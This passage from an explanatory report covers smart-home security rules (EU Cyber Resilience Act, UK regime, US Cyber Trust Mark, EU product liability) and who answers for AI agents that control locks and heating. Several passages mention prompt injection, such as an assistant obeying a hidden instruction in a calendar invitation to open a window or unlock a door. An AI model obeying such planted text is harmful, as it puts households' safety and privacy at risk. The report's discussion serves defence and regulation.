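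The family gives up some convenience, because the agent can't let in a babysitter or show the family the hall, and a forwarding filter will sometimes miss an appointment. They also have to maintain the checking program, which is as sensitive as the hub because anyone who takes it over gets the token for every device. If they later connect the lock to its maker's cloud, they will open a second route to the lock that the program doesn't check.

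Before they rely on the arrangement, they should test it with a command to unlock the door and another to set the heating to 30 degrees. They should send both straight to the checking program, using the agent's login. If they ask the agent instead, the model may refuse, and they won't have tested the check.

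## Who has to keep devices and agents secure, and for how long?

A family can maintain its own checking program, but only the maker can repair a flaw in the lock's software. For most of the history of smart devices, no law required makers to do so. From 11 December 2027, the European Union will require makers of connected products to fix security flaws for as long as people can expect to use the product, usually at least five years. These rules suit an assistant that comes with a speaker, but are a much poorer fit for a free agent framework. An owner who installs one may find that nobody else has to keep it secure.

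### Why did makers leave known faults in place?

A shopper can compare the price and picture quality of two cameras, but can't know whether either maker will still fix security flaws in three years. A maker that pays for those fixes has to charge more for a camera that looks no better. The economist George Akerlof described the same problem in 1970 for used cars, where sellers can't get a fair price for good cars because buyers can't tell them from bad ones.

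Makers also bear little of the harm. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2018 that the Mirai attack on Krebs on Security cost the owners of about 24,000 hijacked devices $324,000 in electricity and internet traffic. That is $13.50 per device, which few owners would notice, so few had reason to complain to the maker.

Devices also stay in use after their software has gone out of date. *Software Update Practices on Smart Home IoT Devices* (Prakash, Xie and Huang, 2022) examined network traffic from real homes and found that many devices appeared to use old, vulnerable versions of common software components although newer versions were available. The evidence is indirect because the version numbers came from labels that devices attach to their web requests.

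Buyers usually can't find out how long support will last. In 2024, US Federal Trade Commission staff checked the makers' web pages for 184 connected products and couldn't find this information for 163 of them (89%). Yet people seem to care how long support lasts when they are told. Morgner and colleagues asked more than 1,400 people to choose between imaginary products in *Security Update Labels* (2020). The guaranteed update period accounted for 8% to 35% of the choice, depending on how risky the type of product seemed.

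### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | What it asks of makers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard | No shared default passwords, a way to report flaws, software updates and ten further groups of measures | Voluntary; first published in 2020 |
| UK product security regime | No shared or easily guessed default passwords, a contact for reporting flaws, and a published minimum period for security updates | In force since 29 April 2024 |
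| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Secure design, fixes throughout a support period, and reports of flaws that attackers are using | Reporting since 11 September 2026; the main duties from 11 December 2027 |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | A label for wireless consumer products that meet its security requirements | Voluntary; the regulator wants labels on products in 2027 |

The UK took its three requirements from the top of the ETSI list. It sets no minimum period for updates, so a maker can comply by promising a short one. The UK rules also exempt most desktop and laptop computers, including a Mac mini that runs a home agent.

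The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires makers to provide security support for at least five years, unless people can expect to use the product for less time. Makers must tell buyers, at the time of purchase, the month and year when support ends. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years after its release. Most devices already in homes won't benefit, because the main duties start in December 2027 and apply to older products only if somebody substantially modifies them after that.

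The reporting duty does cover older products. A maker that learns of an "actively exploited" vulnerability must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The maker must also inform affected users. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, confirmed in September that the reporting website was running.

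This duty wouldn't have applied to the flaw in Shark's vacuums, which went unfixed for twenty weeks, because there was no public evidence that criminals had used it. The duty to fix flaws promptly, which begins in December 2027, would apply to such a flaw. The Act also covers the servers that let owners control a device remotely, so a maker can't treat a fault like Shark's or DJI's as outside the product.

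The US label has moved slowly. The government announced it in 2023, and the FCC, the communications regulator, adopted the programme in 2024. The testing company UL withdrew as lead administrator in December 2025, partly because of the FCC chairman's concerns about UL's ties to China, according to *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The ioXt Alliance replaced UL in April 2026.

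The FCC is taking comments until 23 December on a plan to make companies renew their certification every three years. *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) adds that the FCC may require more frequent checks for baby monitors, home security cameras and children's products. A code on the label would direct shoppers to the promised support period. The FCC has also asked how it should handle labelled products that break the rules (Geller, 2026, *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*).

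The label covers a device along with the app and servers it needs, but not third-party components outside the maker's control. So a labelled speaker could take commands from another company's agent that nobody has tested for the label.

### Is a successful prompt injection a reportable vulnerability?

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition doesn't mention prompt injection. The Act names two attacks on AI, data poisoning and adversarial attacks, but only in a passage about AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk.

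On an ordinary reading, the definition covers an assistant that follows an instruction in a calendar invitation to open a window. But the maker has to report the weakness only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited it without the system owner's permission. The attack in the Tel Aviv flat wouldn't qualify, because the researchers used their own accounts. The same attack by a burglar would, but the maker might never learn of it.

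A maker must also report severe incidents, including those that damage a product's ability to protect important functions. A prompt injection that unlocks a front door could plausibly count as one. The European Commission published non-binding guidance on the Act in July 2026. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports no position on prompt injection but says later guidance may cover the overlap with the EU's AI Act.

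The question becomes more important in December 2027, when makers will no longer be allowed to sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Google doesn't think anyone can permanently solve prompt injection. If susceptibility to it counted as a known exploitable vulnerability, no company could sell an assistant that reads email.

The guidance accepts that some risk will remain, but a maker that can't reduce it enough may have to change what the product does. For a home assistant, the maker could require a PIN before the assistant unlocks a door, or not let it control locks at all. This suggests a more workable reading, in which the unlawful flaw is the missing PIN check rather than the model's vulnerability to misleading text. Regulators and courts have yet to confirm this reading.

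### Three products, three answers

The table applies the EU rules to three ways of getting an agent. The row on manufacturers closely follows the text of the Act, but the other two rows are interpretation.

| | Assistant sold with a speaker | Hub with a built-in model | Free agent framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the manufacturer's duties? | The company that sells the speaker under its name | The company that sells the hub under its name | Nobody, if the publisher doesn't earn money from it |
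| Who must report a real attack by prompt injection? | Probably the speaker's maker | Probably the hub's maker | At most a supporting organisation, from December 2027 |
| Who answers for a model update? | The speaker's maker | The hub's maker, unless the owner chose the model | Unclear; perhaps the model's provider under liability law |

Most of a smart speaker's assistant runs on distant servers, and software that people only use remotely normally falls outside the Act. But the Act covers remote software that the maker developed, or had developed, if the product needs it for one of its functions. This includes the assistant of a speaker that can't answer without it. The Act also lists smart-home virtual assistants as "important" products, which face stricter checks before sale.

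The case is harder when the speaker's maker rents the model from another company, because the maker didn't design it. The maker would still have to include the risk in its own security assessment, since the customer bought one product and can't inspect its parts.

When an update changes how the assistant behaves, the maker has to decide whether the update is a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment. Under the Act, an update is a substantial modification if it increases the security risk or changes the product's purpose in a way the maker hadn't foreseen. The Act gives the example of adding a new way to enter data into an app. An update that lets an assistant read the owner's calendar seems similar.

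Google plans to finish switching people's existing speakers from Assistant to Gemini four months before the main duties begin, so a change that might have been a good test will come too early. Smaller changes will be harder to judge. A new version of the same model may have the same features but follow hidden instructions more often, and the maker can only find this out by testing each version.

A company that builds a free, downloadable model into its hub is responsible for the whole hub. It must check that the model doesn't weaken the hub's security. If it finds a vulnerability in the model, it must tell the model's developer and also deal with it. The company can't patch a model like ordinary code, so it would probably have to retrain the model, replace it, or limit which commands the hub accepts from it.

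A hub sold in December 2027 would need at least five years of support, and by December 2032 the newest AI models may not fit in its memory. When a phone can't run the latest operating system, the European Union requires its maker to keep fixing the latest version it can run. A similar rule for hubs would mean supporting an old model for years. A fixed check on the model's commands would be easier to maintain, because its rules don't depend on which model is in use.

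Owners who replace the model themselves don't become manufacturers, because they aren't supplying the hub to anyone. A shop that installs a different model and sells the modified hubs might become a manufacturer. The original maker could argue that it isn't responsible for a model the owner chose, but the Act requires it to consider "reasonably foreseeable use", so this argument would be weak if the hub's settings page offered a list of other models.

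**The free framework.** The Act doesn't treat free open-source software as being on the market if its publisher doesn't make money from it. Under the Commission's guidance, as Orrick explains it, an individual who publishes a free version has no duties for that version, and neither do people who contribute code but don't control the releases. A company or foundation that gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use may count as a "steward". A steward needs a documented security policy, but authorities can't fine it under the Act.

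The guidance is somewhat more lenient about donations than the Act itself. One passage of the Act lists donations above a project's costs as a possible sign of commercial activity, although it exempts donations accepted without the aim of making a profit. Under the guidance, a donation link doesn't show an intention to profit, even if the donations exceed the costs, unless people effectively have to donate to get the software. A court could reject this interpretation, so a project that relies on it takes a risk.

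Official pages also give different impressions of when stewards must start reporting. *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that "all entities must now report". *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, from ENISA, the EU agency that runs the reporting website, says that stewards will use the site "once applicable". ENISA's wording fits the Act better, because only the article on manufacturers' reports applies from September 2026, while the article on stewards applies from December 2027.

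When an owner installs OpenClaw and connects it to a cloud model, the Act probably doesn't apply to the model, because its provider runs it remotely and didn't build it as part of the owner's system. The provider can still change the model overnight. The lock's maker must fix flaws in the lock, but a lock that opens on a valid command has worked correctly. The owner therefore has to choose the components, install the updates and retest the safeguards after each change of model, much as a manufacturer would. A company that sells a box with the same framework installed would be legally required to do these tasks.

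### Who pays for the damage?

The Cyber Resilience Act mainly lets authorities order corrections and impose fines. People harmed by defective products can seek compensation under the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers liable even if they weren't careless. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that come onto the market after that date.

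The directive treats software, including software used online, as a product, and a missing security update can count as a defect. If a smart speaker's maker updates the assistant's model and the new version turns off the heating during a frost, a family whose pipes burst could claim compensation from the maker. The family would still have to prove that the assistant was defective and caused the damage.

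The family would have a harder case if the framework were free. The directive excludes open-source software developed outside a commercial activity, so the model's provider may be the only software company the family could claim from. The provider could answer that its model was never meant to control a boiler without a safety check. The directive also doesn't compensate people for a loss of privacy alone, so it may not cover a family watched by a stranger through their vacuum's camera, though data protection law might.

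### Objections from makers and open-source developers

In April 2023, the Eclipse Foundation and other open-source organisations warned in an open letter that the early draft of the Cyber Resilience Act could make volunteers and charities responsible for software they gave away. Lawmakers responded by narrowing the definition of commercial activity and creating the lighter duties for stewards. These changes protect volunteers but produce the gap that owners of free agents now face.

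Dozens of security experts raised a different concern that October. They argued that requiring reports within 24 hours would give governments a collection of unfixed flaws that spies or thieves might exploit. The final text keeps the deadline but lets the authority receiving a report delay sharing it in exceptional circumstances. A delay limits how many people learn of an unfixed flaw, although at least one government office still does.

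Large manufacturers warned that there would be too few independent experts to assess their products in time. In the US, where the label is voluntary, the main worry is lawsuits. Wiley points out that the FCC gave participating companies no legal protection, so a customer whose labelled camera is hacked could still sue. A careful manufacturer might therefore decide it's safer to make no promises about security.

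### Have the rules changed products?

The best evidence of change is that more makers tell researchers how to report a flaw. In yearly surveys for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, the share of consumer IoT makers that did so rose from about 10% in 2018 to 27% in 2022. The rise may partly reflect preparation for the UK's law, which the government had announced by then but wasn't yet enforcing. However, the surveys had no comparison group, and makers that publish a contact address don't necessarily fix the flaws reported to them.

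Certification doesn't guarantee security either. DJI's Romo vacuum was certified to the ETSI standard, yet one customer could reach about 7,000 Romos through the company's servers. No published study seems to compare the security of devices sold before and after the UK rules took effect.

It is too early to judge the EU's main requirements, but many companies appear unprepared. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026), a blog post, cites a survey by the Linux Foundation's research group and the Open Source Security Foundation in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Cyber Resilience Act, a higher share than the year before. Greenbone sells security products and has an interest in alarming its readers, but the survey was not its own.

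The rules may have the least effect where they are most needed, as with the unbranded TV boxes that Kimwolf infected. Buyers often cannot identify the maker of these boxes. EU law places duties on the importer in such cases, but a family that orders a box directly from an overseas seller may not be dealing with any European company.
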